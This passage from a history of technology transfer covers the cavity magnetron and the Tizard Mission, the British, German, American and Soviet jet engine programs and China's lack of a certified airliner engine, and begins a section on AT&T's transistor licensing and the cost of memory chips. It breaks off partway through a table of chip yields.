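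A cavity magnetron is a copper block with a hole through the middle and a ring of smaller holes, the cavities, around it. A slot connects each cavity to the central hole. A heated cathode in the center gives off electrons, and a high voltage pulls them toward the copper. A magnetic field along the axis bends their paths, so they circle the cathode. As they sweep past the slots, they set up electrical oscillations in the cavities, much as air blown across the mouth of a bottle produces a note. The oscillations speed up some electrons and slow down others, which bunches them into spokes. These spokes rotate in step with the oscillations and add energy to them. A wire loop in one cavity carries the power out to the antenna. The size of the cavities fixes the wavelength, and the solid copper conducts away heat that would ruin a more delicate tube.

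### An idea with many inventors

Researchers in at least 12 countries had studied magnetrons before 1939, according to *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age* (Brittain, 1985). Albert Hull of the American company General Electric built the first one while looking for a way around another company's patent on the triode, then the standard amplifying tube. Companies and inventors filed about 2,000 magnetron patents between 1920 and 1945.

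The cavities were not a British idea either. Arthur Samuel of Bell Telephone Laboratories applied for a patent on a four-cavity magnetron in 1934, though his design needed a coil for its magnet and could use only weak fields. German, Soviet and Japanese engineers had their own versions by 1939. In 1937 a British scientist proposed a metal block with six or eight holes to the Royal Navy, which replied that its tube department was too busy.

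John Randall and Henry Boot knew almost nothing of this. They worked for Oliphant at Birmingham, on the secret radar research that had been closed to Frisch and Peierls. According to Redhead (2001) in *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and Its Introduction into Canada*, they settled the basic design in one afternoon in November 1939. They first ran the magnetron on 21 February 1940, and it produced about 400 watts at a wavelength of 9.8 centimeters. Wax sealed its joints, and a pump maintained the vacuum.

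Eric Megaw turned this into a usable tube at the General Electric Company (GEC) in London, a British firm unconnected with the American General Electric. He ran the magnetron in very short pulses at high voltage and replaced its thin tungsten filament with a much thicker cathode coated in oxide, which let him reach high power without burning out the tube. Henri Gutton had developed the new cathode in Paris, and his colleague Maurice Ponte brought samples to London in early May 1940, days before the German attack on France. Ponte went home without learning about the cavities. GEC drilled some of the early copies using the chamber of a Colt revolver as a guide, and by August it had a ten-kilowatt magnetron with eight cavities.

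In *The Cavity Magnetron*, Blanchard, Galati and van Genderen (2013) largely succeed in showing that the device was not simply a British invention. But they accept that Birmingham made the first high-power version that others could easily reproduce and that suited mass production. Britain's lead in 1940 was therefore in engineering, and the people who had thought of the cavities earlier gained very little from being first.

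### The decision to give it away

Early in 1940 Henry Tizard, who chaired the committee that had started Britain's radar program, suggested that Britain share its military secrets with the United States and Canada in return for help with technology and production. The fall of France in June made the case much stronger, because Germany could now draw on the industry of most of western Europe, while British factories were already busy with other war work.

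Tizard thought Britain would gain most by handing over what it knew, without demanding American secrets in return, and then using American factories. Churchill, who had become prime minister in May, disagreed at first, as did Robert Watson-Watt, the leading figure in British radar. Some also feared that anything the Americans learned would reach German intelligence. Churchill approved the mission on 9 August, after weeks of argument that Redhead considers extraordinarily shortsighted. The American army and navy expected to learn little from British radar.

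The Tizard Mission assembled in Washington in September 1940 with a black metal box of blueprints and manuals, and GEC's magnetron number 12. The MAUD committee did not finish its report on the atomic bomb until July 1941, though some accounts put that report in the box.

On 19 September two of the mission's physicists, Edward Bowen and John Cockcroft, showed the magnetron to members of the US government's new Microwave Committee. The committee had spent the summer surveying American work and concluded that short-wave radar was promising but lacked an adequate source of power. Its chairman, Alfred Loomis, told Secretary of War Stimson that the British disclosures put the Americans two years ahead of where they had been. Stimson wrote in his diary that "we were getting infinitely more from the British than we could give them". The British badly wanted the Norden bombsight, but Roosevelt refused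 their request for it.

Loomis's figure of two years is the best contemporary estimate of how long Britain could have stayed ahead of the United States by keeping the magnetron secret. He made it in the excitement of the first few weeks, and it may be too high, since Bell already employed Samuel, who had patented a cavity magnetron. He was one of the five Bell tube experts who met Bowen and Cockcroft on 3 October to arrange a test. But Bell had known of Samuel's idea for six years without making a radar tube from it, and the US Army had given up on short waves in 1936 because the magnetrons it tried were too weak. Despite its enormous size, American industry had no reason to make the tube until somebody showed that it could work.

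### From one tube to a million

The working British magnetron was evidently more useful to Bell than the documents. Bell ran it on 6 October and got at least ten kilowatts. Its engineers then X-rayed the tube and found eight cavities, although the British drawings showed six. They suspected a trick until Megaw, reached by telephone in London, remembered that he had changed the design for number 12 and forgotten to update the drawings.

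The US government ordered 30 copies of the British magnetron from Bell. Redhead found that Bell had delivered five by 2 December, so the common story that it made all 30 in October is wrong. Even so, Bell took only two months to copy the most advanced radar tube in the world. The Canadian company Northern Electric had satisfactory magnetrons by early February 1941, though nobody in Canada had heard of such a tube before September 1940.

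Making whole radars took far more people. The Microwave Committee decided it needed a central laboratory, and in October 1940 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to house one. The Radiation Laboratory, a name chosen to suggest nuclear physics, had about 30 physicists by mid-December. Many had worked on particle accelerators and so knew high-frequency equipment, but none had built a short-wave radar. On 4 January 1941 they picked up echoes from the Boston skyline with a set on an MIT roof. Its separate antennas for sending and receiving would not fit in an aircraft, but within a week they had made a switch that let one antenna do both. In March they flew a radar that could detect a surfaced submarine at three miles. By August 1945 the laboratory employed 3,897 people.

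Brittain puts American wartime spending on radar at more than $2 billion, more than the country spent on the atomic bomb. The Radiation Laboratory's own work cost about $100 million. Equipment it designed accounted for about $1.35 billion, nearly half of American radar spending, which implies a total closer to $3 billion. The armed forces spent about $13 on equipment the laboratory designed for every dollar that went to the laboratory itself. Research took a similarly small share of the Manhattan Project's money. Sets that worked in the laboratory often needed extensive redesign before a factory could make them, and the laboratory had to teach the new techniques to firms that had never seen a radar, including a maker of car locks.

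The magnetron itself went through a similar change. British engineers drilled the cavities out of solid copper. The American company Raytheon stamped the shape out of thin copper sheet and brazed a stack of the pieces together. *Velocity Modulated Tubes*, the catalog of a museum collection, states that Raytheon reached 2,400 magnetrons a day, while the two main British producers made about 2,000 in the whole of 1941. The comparison is unfair because it sets an American peak against Britain's first full year. The catalog also gives no source for the Raytheon figure and dates it implausibly early, within a few months of the British disclosure. At that rate Raytheon would have made a million tubes in fourteen months. Still, even at a tenth of that rate, it would have matched the two British producers' 1941 output in under two weeks.

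Histories of radar often mention a million magnetrons, but accounts differ on who made them. Some credit Bell with all of them, and others credit the Allies together. Redhead gives the fullest account, estimating that at least six American companies and Canada's Northern Electric made well over a million. This figure therefore covers only North American production, and British production was additional.

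Britain and the United States continued to share what they learned about magnetrons. In September 1941 researchers at Birmingham made magnetrons with wires connecting alternate segments of the copper block, a change called strapping, which raised efficiency from 12% to 55% in one test. Oliphant, then in the United States, told the Americans and Canadians about strapping, and they adopted it at once. Western Electric, Bell's manufacturing arm, later designed a successful three-centimeter magnetron, the 725A, and British firms received the details and developed their own versions. American factories made more than 250,000 of the 725A and shipped about 90,000 abroad under the Lend-Lease program of military aid, most of them apparently to Britain.

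Canada's record suggests that a country could produce good radar without American resources. In 1939 its government refused a $105,000 request for radar research, and its National Research Council had five radio scientists. After the Tizard Mission, Canada, Britain and the United States each began developing a short-wave radar for aiming anti-aircraft guns, to much the same specifications. The Canadians chose the cavity magnetron on 23 October 1940, demonstrated a complete set the following June and were the first of the three to mass-produce a mobile one, according to IEEE Canadian Review's *Last One Standing* (2012). But the United States could supply more sets, and when German V-1 flying bombs attacked London in 1944, most of the short-wave radars aiming the guns were American.

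### Japan and the Soviet Union

Japanese engineers were ahead of the team at Birmingham. In April 1939 Shigeru Nakajima, working with the navy, had an eight-cavity magnetron that produced 500 watts at 10 centimeters, ten months before Randall and Boot got 400 watts from theirs. By 1941 the Japan Radio Company had an all-metal prototype very similar to the first British production tubes. After the war Nakajima saw an early British magnetron in a London museum and at first could not tell it from his own.

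Japan never made the 1941 tube in quantity. Redhead attributes this to a shortage of material for the permanent magnet and of factories to make the tube. The first was a bottleneck input and the second were complementary assets. This explanation comes from Nakajima, who may have preferred to blame supplies, but it fits what else is known about Japan's war economy. Brittain instead points to organization, since the Japanese army and navy did not cooperate on radar and Japan had nothing like the Radiation Laboratory to bring its researchers together. This is closer to Horowitz's theory, but both explanations may well be true.

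The Soviet case is less clear. In 1936 and 1937 two engineers in Leningrad, Alekseev and Malairov, built a four-cavity magnetron that gave about 300 watts at 9 or 10 centimeters. No Soviet radar seems to have used it. Important knowledge was missing, so a failure to mobilize does not fully explain this. Blanchard and colleagues report that more power burned out the cathode, a problem Gutton solved in France, and the two engineers did not describe pulsed operation, which most radars require. They published their results openly in a Soviet journal in 1940, but few people outside the Soviet Union seem to have noticed.

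### The set from Rotterdam

Germany got a British magnetron by accident on 2 February 1943, when a British bomber on its way to attack Cologne crashed near Rotterdam. The bomber carried H2S, a radar that showed the crew a map of the ground below, and the explosive charge meant to destroy the set failed to go off. The magnetron astonished the German engineers who examined it.

Historians disagree about how much the Germans already knew. Redhead says that Germany had done no work on cavity magnetrons. Blanchard and colleagues cite German patents from the 1930s and a May 1943 report, according to which the electronics company Telefunken knew the principle from Soviet research. The two accounts are compatible if the Germans had the idea on paper but had never built a powerful tube. The German military had disliked one early design because its frequency drifted, a fault that the British got around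 by adjusting the receiver to follow the drift. The report was written three months after the crash, when Telefunken's engineers had some reason to claim that they had not been surprised.

Redhead writes that the Germans copied the tube "very rapidly", reproducing even the British type number, but he gives no dates. A second capture is better documented. In 1944 the Germans recovered an American three-centimeter radar from another crashed bomber, and they had its magnetron in production by early 1945. But according to *Velocity Modulated Tubes*, they made only a few tens of their three-centimeter tube before the war ended, and German cavity magnetrons in general came too late for anything but experimental sets.

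The Americans went from a sample to a working radar in under four months, while the Germans had two years and got very little into service. Neither Redhead nor the museum catalog explains the German delay. Incompetence is an unlikely reason, because Germany's radar industry was among the best in the world. Part of the reason may be that a short-wave radar needs suitable receivers, switches and antennas as well as a magnetron. The Allies had had thousands of people working on those since 1940, whereas Germany would have had to develop them from 1943 onward, under bombing and with shortages of almost everything. This is an inference, but it agrees with the Canadian case. Canada was a smaller country, but it received drawings, advice and a share in a common program, and it moved much faster than Germany, which had only the wreckage.

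### Who controlled radar afterward

No one gained a monopoly on radar. The American government owned the patents on the Radiation Laboratory's inventions and could have tried to restrict their use, but the laboratory published its results in 28 volumes, which became standard reference works for electronics engineers everywhere. British firms went on making magnetrons after the war, and French and Swiss firms made them too. Each government decided how to use its own radars, and no supplier could set terms for the rest.

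The United States ended up with the largest industry. Brittain writes that wartime spending gave American microwave technology a momentum that lasted into peacetime, and former members of the Radiation Laboratory helped found the electronics companies around Boston. Britain presumably lost some export sales as a result. But it had its own magnetron factories throughout the war, so it never needed American permission to make radar, whereas for a time it did need permission to get the information it wanted from the joint bomb project that absorbed Tube Alloys.

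Tizard had wanted American production for the war against Germany, and Britain got it, though later than he hoped. The worst of the night bombing was over before the new radars arrived in large numbers, but they came in time to help aircraft find submarines, guide bombers through cloud and shoot down flying bombs. Had Britain kept the secret, it might have stayed ahead of the United States for another two years, but its two main producers made about 2,000 magnetrons in the first of those years.

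## Jet engines: two inventors and many producers

A year after Britain gave the United States the magnetron, it handed over its jet engine. British and German engineers had invented the engine separately in the 1930s, and Germany built far more of them during the war than anyone else. In the 1940s a capable company could copy a jet engine within a few years. Today only a handful of companies make engines for large airliners, and China has tried for about fifty years to match them. Engines are harder to copy now in large part because of the tacit knowledge that has built up in the companies that never stopped making them.

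### How a turbojet works

A turbojet draws in air at the front, and a compressor squeezes it. Burners spray fuel into the compressed air and ignite it, and the hot gas expands through a turbine, a bladed wheel on the same shaft as the compressor. The turbine takes just enough energy from the gas to drive the compressor. The remaining energy drives the gas out through a nozzle at the back as a fast jet, which pushes the aircraft forward.

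The difficulty is that the turbine and the compressor both waste energy. In a perfect engine, the ratio of the turbine's work to the compressor's equals the ratio of the gas temperature to the temperature of the compressed air, both measured from absolute zero. A real engine needs that temperature ratio to be at least 1 divided by the product of the two efficiencies. Frank Whittle, the British inventor, wanted to compress air to four times its original pressure, which heats air at 15°C to about 155°C. If the compressor and turbine are each 70% efficient, the gas has to reach about 600°C just to keep the engine turning. At 80% efficiency, about 400°C is enough. Only heat beyond that produces thrust, but hotter gas weakens the turbine blades.

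Most experts thought the losses were too great for an engine to work with the metals available. Whittle (1945), in *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine*, recalled that they took the poor efficiency of existing machines for granted, while he expected to improve it greatly. He also saw that flight would help, because the cold air at high altitude lowers the temperature the engine needs and the aircraft's speed helps compress the air. His targets were still far beyond anything in use. As far as he knew, no single-stage compressor of the kind he wanted had exceeded a pressure ratio of about 2.5. His turbine had to produce over 3,000 horsepower from a wheel roughly 16 inches across. When he looked for help with the burner at a trade fair in 1936, most of the firms he asked thought his requirements were far too stringent.

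Whittle chose a centrifugal compressor, which flings air outward from a spinning disc. It was bulky but fairly simple to build, and piston engines already used small ones as superchargers. The alternative, an axial compressor, pushes air straight back through rows of small blades. It makes a slimmer engine and can reach higher pressures, but in the 1940s its blades tended to crack and fly off. All large jet engines now use axial compressors.

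### Whittle and von Ohain

Whittle was a 22-year-old Royal Air Force officer when he applied for his patent. The Air Ministry turned the idea down as impractical, and so did the companies he approached. By 1935 the patent had lapsed because he had not paid the renewal fee. Two former officers then found him backers, and in March 1936 they set up a company, Power Jets, with £2,000. Its first engine ran a year later and repeatedly accelerated out of control because fuel had collected unnoticed in the combustion chamber.

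Hans von Ohain, a young German physicist, began working on a jet engine in 1934 and soon had the support of the aircraft manufacturer Ernst Heinkel. His first engine burned gas, which avoided some of the trouble Whittle had with liquid fuel. Mortimer's *Thesis on the development of the jet engine* notes that the date of its first run is disputed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Jet Age in Review* gives the dates of the first flights.

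| | Whittle | Von Ohain |
|---|---|---|
| Patent application | January 1930 | mid-1930s |
| First run | 12 April 1937 | March 1937 (von Ohain) or September 1937 (Heinkel) |
| First flight | 15 May 1941 | 27 August 1939 |

Whittle had the idea first, but von Ohain's engine flew almost 21 months before Whittle's. This was presumably in part because Heinkel had an aircraft factory and money to spend, while Power Jets had neither.

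Von Ohain's work may not have been entirely independent of Whittle's. The British authorities never made Whittle's 1930 patent secret. According to the University of Cambridge's *A Simplified Chronology of Early Turbojet Development*, the German Trade Commission in London bought copies in 1931 and sent them to research establishments and manufacturers across Germany. Mortimer suspects that von Ohain's professors at Göttingen discussed the patent, but he has no evidence that they told their student about it. Von Ohain maintained that he found it only after he had developed his own design. Either way, the patent did not stop others from copying Whittle. Anyone could buy a copy and learn the idea, and the patent had lapsed before anyone could build the engine.

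### The story of the neglected inventor

British officials can fairly be said to have neglected Whittle before 1939, but from July 1939 the government paid all of Power Jets's costs. These came to about £1.3 million by the end of 1943, more than sixty times what private investors had put in. In the popular British account, officials neglected Whittle and large companies then took his invention from him. That account is wrong about the years after 1939, according to Nahum (2002), in *World War to Cold War*, a history of the British aircraft industry.

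In *Making Jet Engines in World War II*, Giffard (2016) goes further and disputes that lone inventors were central at all. She gives most of the credit to the established engine companies, whose production engineers turned experimental machines into engines factories could make. In a review of the book, Russell explains that this work mattered so much because designers had to keep changing the engine as they learned what the factory could make. Whittle wanted Power Jets to control the design while other firms did the manufacturing, which slowed the exchange between designers and manufacturers.

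Events at Rover, the car company the government chose to manufacture Whittle's W.2B engine, support her. Power Jets and Rover quarreled over who had the final say on the design, and officials spent months drafting rules to settle the dispute. The government also wanted Rover to prepare for mass production before anyone had made the engine work properly. Rover received about £1.5 million and delivered almost no usable engines. By November 1942 the ministry had so little faith in the W.2B that it limited production to 200 engines for about fifty aircraft, expecting the engines to wear out quickly.

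Early in 1943 Rolls-Royce, Britain's most respected maker of piston engines, took over Rover's jet factory. Ernest Hives, the head of Rolls-Royce, promised to treat the jet as "just another aero engine". The W.2B, renamed the Welland, soon became reliable enough to run for 150 hours between overhauls. Rolls-Royce had not invented the turbojet, but its testing methods, skilled workers and long experience of making reliable aircraft engines were complementary assets in Teece's sense. Much of the know-how was tacit.

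Giffard may still underrate the inventor. Mortimer quotes her earlier thesis, which concluded that the work of Whittle and von Ohain had no lasting consequences. He objects that the government research establishment at Farnborough, which she credits instead, had dismissed Whittle's proposal in 1929 and began serious work on jet engines only after Power Jets had shown that one could run. Farnborough's axial compressors eventually prevailed. But the engines that Britain gave to the Americans in 1941 and supplied to the Soviet Union in 1946 were of Whittle's type, so his work had considerable consequences for about a decade.

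### What became of Power Jets

The government considered having Rolls-Royce take over Power Jets as well, but the two companies could not agree on a price. Stafford Cripps, the minister of aircraft production, decided to nationalize Power Jets and make it a research center for the whole industry. Its directors learned of the plan on 6 January 1944, the day the government announced the jet to the public and named Whittle as its inventor. Cripps told them that if they refused his terms, he would take the plant, which the state had paid for, and move the workers to a new government company, leaving Power Jets with only its patents and other paper assets. The directors accepted £135,500.

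Whittle himself had urged Cripps in 1943 to nationalize the entire jet industry, and he had waived his own financial interest. He hoped that the new state company would design engines and build trial batches for private manufacturers to copy. Rolls-Royce and another engine maker, de Havilland, threatened to stop cooperating if the company did so. In July 1946 the government turned the company into a research establishment, and sixteen of its engineers resigned.

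The state now owned Whittle's patents, laboratory and company, but it still could not put him in charge of the industry. Rolls-Royce no longer needed him, having run a new engine of its own, the Nene, in October 1944, about six months after starting work on it. The Nene gave 5,000 pounds of thrust, more than any other jet engine at the time and over three times what the W.2B had given two years earlier.

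### Why Germany built the most

Germany was far ahead in jet engine output during the war. It built more than 6,500 engines, while Rolls-Royce and de Havilland built 745 between them and American companies built 296.

Giffard attributes the German figure to shortage. Several new piston-engined aircraft had failed or arrived late, and the air ministry needed something that could match the superior Allied fighters. A jet engine was cheaper. According to Russell, the main German model, the Junkers Jumo 004, took about 700 hours of labor to build, compared with 3,000 for a typical piston engine. The British Welland took many times more labor than the Jumo. The Jumo's designers used as little scarce metal as they could, as Key.Aero's *Wartime German jet engines were made on a vast scale* also emphasizes, and the factories relied on brutally treated workers.

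German engines were correspondingly poor. The Jumo needed an overhaul after 25 hours, and about a third of the engines never entered service because of defects. If two-thirds of 6,500 engines each ran for 25 hours before an overhaul, they provided about 108,000 hours in total. At 150 hours each, the 745 British engines would have provided about 112,000. This calculation is crude because both countries made several models and mechanics could overhaul and reuse engines, but it suggests that counting engines greatly overstates the German lead.

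Von Ohain had little to do with this production. The air ministry gave most of its support to Junkers and BMW, both established engine makers, and passed them the latest research on axial compressors. Heinkel's production engine was still unfinished when the war ended. Nahum thinks Britain lost time by backing its inventor until 1943, while Germany turned to its engine industry early. The delay did not put Britain far behind Germany, since both countries' jet fighters first went into action in the summer of 1944. Germany then lost the war and its aircraft industry, so its record is weak evidence of how long a lead in production would have lasted.

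### General Electric's first jets

General Henry Arnold, head of the American army's air forces, saw Whittle's engine in England in April 1941. The Tizard Mission had mentioned British jet research the previous autumn, but Tizard apparently did not know the details. British ministers feared a German invasion and agreed to share the design if the Americans kept it secret. In October an engine, the drawings of the W.2B and a few of Whittle's staff arrived in the United States.

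The historian Virginia Dawson describes what followed in a book on the government's engine laboratory, published online by NASA (2023). Arnold gave the project to General Electric, which had worked since 1917 on turbosuperchargers (compressors driven by a turbine in a piston engine's exhaust). It therefore had alloys that could survive in hot gas and people who knew how to make small, fast turbines. Even so, its engineers did not believe the British engine would work until they saw it running. General Electric's copy powered an aircraft on 1 October 1942, about a year after the shipment. General Electric also helped the British, sending Power Jets some of its own compressor wheels when British ones were bursting at full speed.

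Rover and General Electric received much the same design, and the difference in results suggests that a company's existing knowledge mattered more than the drawings. But the comparison is not quite fair to Rover, because it had to prepare a factory while General Electric had to make a few engines for a test aircraft. General Electric also seems to have got on better with Whittle (Jones 2013, *Frank Whittle's W2B Turbojet*).

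The United States had begun looking for a jet engine of its own before the British one arrived. In early 1941 the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the predecessor of NASA, set up a committee for this. It included three makers of steam turbines, Allis-Chalmers, Westinghouse and a separate division of General Electric, but none of the companies that made aircraft engines. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *Early Gas Turbines* attributes their absence to heavy war work. Dawson disagrees, because the turbine makers were just as busy, and thinks officials distrusted companies with an interest in keeping the piston engine. All three turbine makers chose the difficult axial compressor, which they knew from their other products. Only the Westinghouse turbojet reached flight testing before the war ended.

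These companies had factories, government contracts and experience with turbines, but secrecy kept their designers from learning how Whittle had simplified the problem. Some of the knowledge leaked anyway. In July 1942, when a Westinghouse engineer described his trouble with combustion at a NACA meeting, a man from General Electric told him to take a tin can and punch some holes in it. This was roughly Whittle's solution, and Westinghouse put 24 such cans in its engine.

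Dawson thinks the committee was right about the long run but wrong about the war. General Electric reached the same view of the compressor. In the company's *The Story of the 1st US Jet Engine*, a GE engineer recalls that Whittle's compressor looked like something from a vacuum cleaner. GE soon moved on to axial engines.

### The Nene in America and Russia

Rolls-Royce looked abroad for customers after the war. Pratt & Whitney, a leading American maker of piston engines, bought a license to make the Nene and built it as the J42 for the Navy's Panther fighter. Pratt & Whitney entered the jet business late through this license, but it did not remain dependent on Rolls-Royce. In April 1952, about five years after the licensing talks, the B-52 bomber made its first flight, powered by eight of Pratt & Whitney's own J57 engines, each with twice the thrust of a Nene. A civil version of the J57 later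 powered the first Boeing 707 airliners.

Britain supplied the Soviet Union with 25 Nenes in 1946. Grace's Guide's *Rolls-Royce Engines* describes them as a gift of goodwill, although other accounts call it a sale. The Soviet Union had no license to make the engine, but the Klimov design bureau took the Nenes apart, measured them, worked out the turbine alloys and produced its own version for the MiG-15 fighter. MiG-15s were fighting American aircraft over Korea by November 1950, about four years at most after the first Nenes arrived. Nahum reports that Soviet factories built more than 39,000 copies. In Britain, the Nene went into only two widely used aircraft before Rolls-Royce replaced it with a newer engine.

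The Soviet engineers had already put captured German jet engines into production. They also had 25 working examples of an engine with a single compressor wheel and a single turbine wheel, which was much easier to understand than a modern engine with thousands of blades. Gilli and Gilli would expect such a copy to succeed. The scientific lead was also worth little in this case because the leader handed over the finished product.

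By 1949, five years after jets entered service, Britain could not stop either superpower from making them. It did keep its own industry, which Nahum credits to the skill of companies such as Rolls-Royce and to a wartime committee in which British engine companies shared their results and left patents for later. He judges that British engines were technically superior to their competitors in the early postwar years. But many of the aircraft that needed engines, including most airliners, were American, and by the mid-1960s Pratt & Whitney supplied the engines for most of the West's jet airliners.

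### Why so few companies make airliner engines

General Electric, Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce now dominate the market for large airliner engines. All three were building jet engines by 1950. Of the turbine makers on the 1941 committee, only General Electric still makes jet engines. It also makes engines for smaller airliners through CFM, a joint venture with the French company Safran.

An airliner engine has to run for thousands of hours between overhauls, and its maker has to prove to regulators that it is safe. Airlines also want a supplier that can repair it anywhere for decades. In *Why Jet Engines Aren't “Made In China”*, the blogger Aakash adds that profit margins are low and each new design takes years, so a newcomer has few chances to learn from its mistakes. Existing companies have records of how their metals, coatings and bearings behaved in service, and staff who remember why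 earlier designs failed. A rival can buy an engine and take it apart, but this will not reveal how to cast turbine blades of consistent quality in large numbers.

Even with its experience, Rolls-Royce went bankrupt in 1971 while developing the RB211, a large engine for a new American airliner. The British government nationalized the company and paid to finish the engine, which Nahum calls an excellent national investment. Britain kept its place among jet engine producers partly because of this state funding.

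### China's engines

China has had plenty of foreign help with jet engines. *Powering Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, traces China's military engine program to British technology sales in the 1970s and Russian assistance after the Soviet Union collapsed. Yet CSIS's *Tech Edge* found in January 2026 that China still could not produce a certified jet engine. The C919, the airliner China hopes will compete with Boeing and Airbus, flies with CFM engines, and the CJ-1000A, the Chinese engine meant to replace them, was still in development.

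In the report, Girishankar and his co-authors class jet engines among the technologies that require decades-long partnerships and very strict certification. They contrast these with steel, batteries and rare earths, which China dominates through scale and coordinated supply chains. Aakash similarly argues that China does best when it can quickly produce a mature technology in large quantities, while success in jet engines comes from slow improvement and consistent quality.

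China's lack of a certified airliner engine has not stopped it from making military engines in quantity, because those do not need the same certification and can wear out much sooner. A General Electric executive told FlightGlobal that Chinese turbofans, the type of jet engine used in modern airliners and fighters, were "catching up" but still less capable than Western ones. His company is a competitor that sells engines to the US military, so he has reasons both to praise its products and to warn about China's. Still, China remains behind after fifty years of effort, whereas the Soviet effort took four. Soviet engineers copied a simple engine at the start of the jet age, while the Chinese have been trying to catch up with companies that kept improving theirs.

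In late May 2025, during a trade dispute, the US government suspended licenses to export engines and other equipment for the C919. China, which processes about 90% of the world's rare earths, had been restricting exports of them. Washington lifted the suspension in early July as the two governments eased their restrictions on each other. The United States could cut off the engines for an aircraft that a Chinese company designed, assembled and sold, but China could bargain with rare earths, which Western manufacturers needed. The suspension lasted only about five weeks, too short a time to show how long C919 production could have continued without new engines.

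## Transistors and memory chips: American invention, Japanese and Korean production

Production of memory chips, which hold the data a computer is working on, has moved between countries far more than production of jet engines. American engineers invented the chips, but Japanese companies took over most production in the early 1980s, and South Korean companies overtook the Japanese in the 1990s.

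### Why AT&T shared the transistor

A transistor switches or amplifies electric current. Vacuum tubes did the same job, but they were bulky and often burned out. A transistor is made of a semiconductor, a material such as germanium or silicon whose conductivity engineers can control. John Bardeen, Walter Brattain and William Shockley invented the transistor in 1947 at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. According to *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a history of the government's role in the semiconductor industry, Bell Labs feared that the military would classify the device, so it told the military only a week before it told the public.

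In 1952, AT&T began licensing the transistor on standard terms to companies that paid a $25,000 advance against royalties. It had seemed able to keep the invention to itself, since it owned the patents, the manufacturer Western Electric, and a telephone network that could use transistors.

AT&T was generous partly because the government had filed an antitrust suit in January 1949 to separate it from Western Electric, and its managers did not want to draw attention to the company's market power by charging high prices. Some of its engineers also expected to gain from sharing. Jack Morton, who led transistor development, argued that AT&T could use the advances other companies made, according to the Computer History Museum's *1952*.

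In April 1952 more than 100 people from about 40 licensee companies spent nine days learning how to make transistors and visited Western Electric's factory. Much of what they learned was tacit knowledge that the patents left out. Jack Kilby, who later helped invent the integrated circuit, took the course. Sony, then a struggling young company, bought a license in 1953 and by 1957 had a pocket radio that sold over 1.5 million units.

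*Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) estimates how the licensing affected later invention. Because patents cite the earlier patents they build on, the study compares citations to 72 of AT&T's transistor patents with citations to other companies' patents from the same year and technical field that had been cited equally often before 1952. After the licensing began, citations to the transistor patents rose by about 135% relative to the comparison group. They did not rise further when the royalties fell to zero in 1956, which suggests that access and instruction mattered more than price. The comparison group is the study's weak point, since hardly any other patents of the period were as important as those on the transistor. The study also cannot show whether the later inventions would have come without the licensing, but more slowly.

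### The 1956 consent decree

The Defense Department relied on Bell Labs for weapons research and lobbied against breaking up AT&T. In January 1956 the company settled the antitrust case by accepting a consent decree, a court order that both sides agree to. AT&T kept Western Electric, but in return it had to stay out of every business except telecommunications and license all its existing patents free of charge, except to three large companies that already had exchange agreements with it. The decree covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired American patents.

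*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect on later inventions by matching 4,533 of the patents with about 70,000 similar patents belonging to others. All 4,533 were published before the lawsuit could have changed what AT&T patented. Citations to the two groups followed the same path from 1949 to 1954. Over the next five years or so, other companies cited the AT&T patents 17% more than the comparison group would predict, or about 1,000 extra citations. Most of the increase came from start-ups and individual inventors, whose citations rose by 32%, compared with about 6% for large, old companies.

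The increase began in 1955, a year before the decree. Watzinger and colleagues explain that AT&T had proposed compulsory licensing of its patents in 1954 as part of a settlement, so other companies could have expected it. But AT&T had proposed charging reasonable royalties, which gave them less reason to expect free licenses. The American Economic Association's summary of the published version dates the increase to 1956, which would mean it did not begin before the year of the decree.

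The study found no increase in telecommunications equipment, the industry the lawsuit was about. AT&T's telephone companies kept buying from Western Electric, so a rival with free use of the patents still had almost nobody to sell to. This fits Teece's view that complementary assets can matter more than the invention, since AT&T kept control only where it owned the customers as well as the patents. The decree also kept AT&T from selling chips to the computer industry, which left that market to younger companies.

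### The government as first customer

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines transistors and other components on a single piece of semiconductor. A British radar engineer, G. W. A. Dummer, described the idea in 1952. Kilby, by then at Texas Instruments, built a working circuit by hand in 1958. In 1959, Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out a way to make one that suited mass production.

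The American army, navy and air force each had a program to miniaturize electronics, and the army alone spent $26 million on its main one. Slomovic notes that the integrated circuit did not fit into any of these programs. The government helped much more as a customer. In 1962 NASA chose integrated circuits for the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon, and the air force soon chose them for the Minuteman II missile. IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, had decided against them for its new computers.

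The US government bought every integrated circuit sold in 1962, for a total of $4 million. Its share was still 85% in 1964 but had fallen to 37% by 1968, when sales reached $312 million. The Computer History Museum's *1962* puts the Apollo order at 200,000 chips costing $20 to $30 each, or $4 million to $6 million. These were small sums even then, but they paid for the early production in which companies learned to make chips cheaply. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, Noyce estimated that $2 million of government research money had led to about $100 million of research spending. He was selling chips to the military at the time, so he had some reason to present the government's role favorably.

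The military also used its position to prevent a monopoly. It wanted a second supplier for each chip, so inventors had to teach their competitors how to make it. But its influence faded as the civilian market grew. Military and aerospace buyers accounted for half of American semiconductor sales in 1960 and 10% in 1979. By then chipmakers were no longer very interested in small orders with unusual specifications, and the Pentagon started a research program to get the advanced chips it wanted. By 1988 the program had cost nearly $1 billion, and only one aircraft was receiving the new chips.

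### What decides the cost of a memory chip

The most common memory chip is dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM. Each cell stores one bit, a 1 or a 0, as the presence or absence of electric charge, and a transistor lets the charge in and out. The charge leaks away within a fraction of a second, so the computer must keep rewriting it. Robert Dennard of IBM devised the modern one-transistor cell in 1966. Intel, which Noyce had co-founded, released the first successful DRAM, the 1103, in 1970.

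Computer makers can usually replace one company's DRAM with another's of the same type, so buyers choose largely on price. The price a company can afford depends on its yield, the share of its chips that work. Factories make chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers, each holding several hundred. Processing a wafer costs about the same whether its chips work or not, so

cost per good chip = cost of the wafer ÷ (chips on the wafer × yield).

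Slomovic gives typical yields for the 1103 when it was new and for a mature logic chip. The last two rows below apply them to an imaginary wafer that costs $1,000 and holds 400 chips, ignoring the cost of packaging.

| | New product (1103) | Mature product |
|---|---|---|
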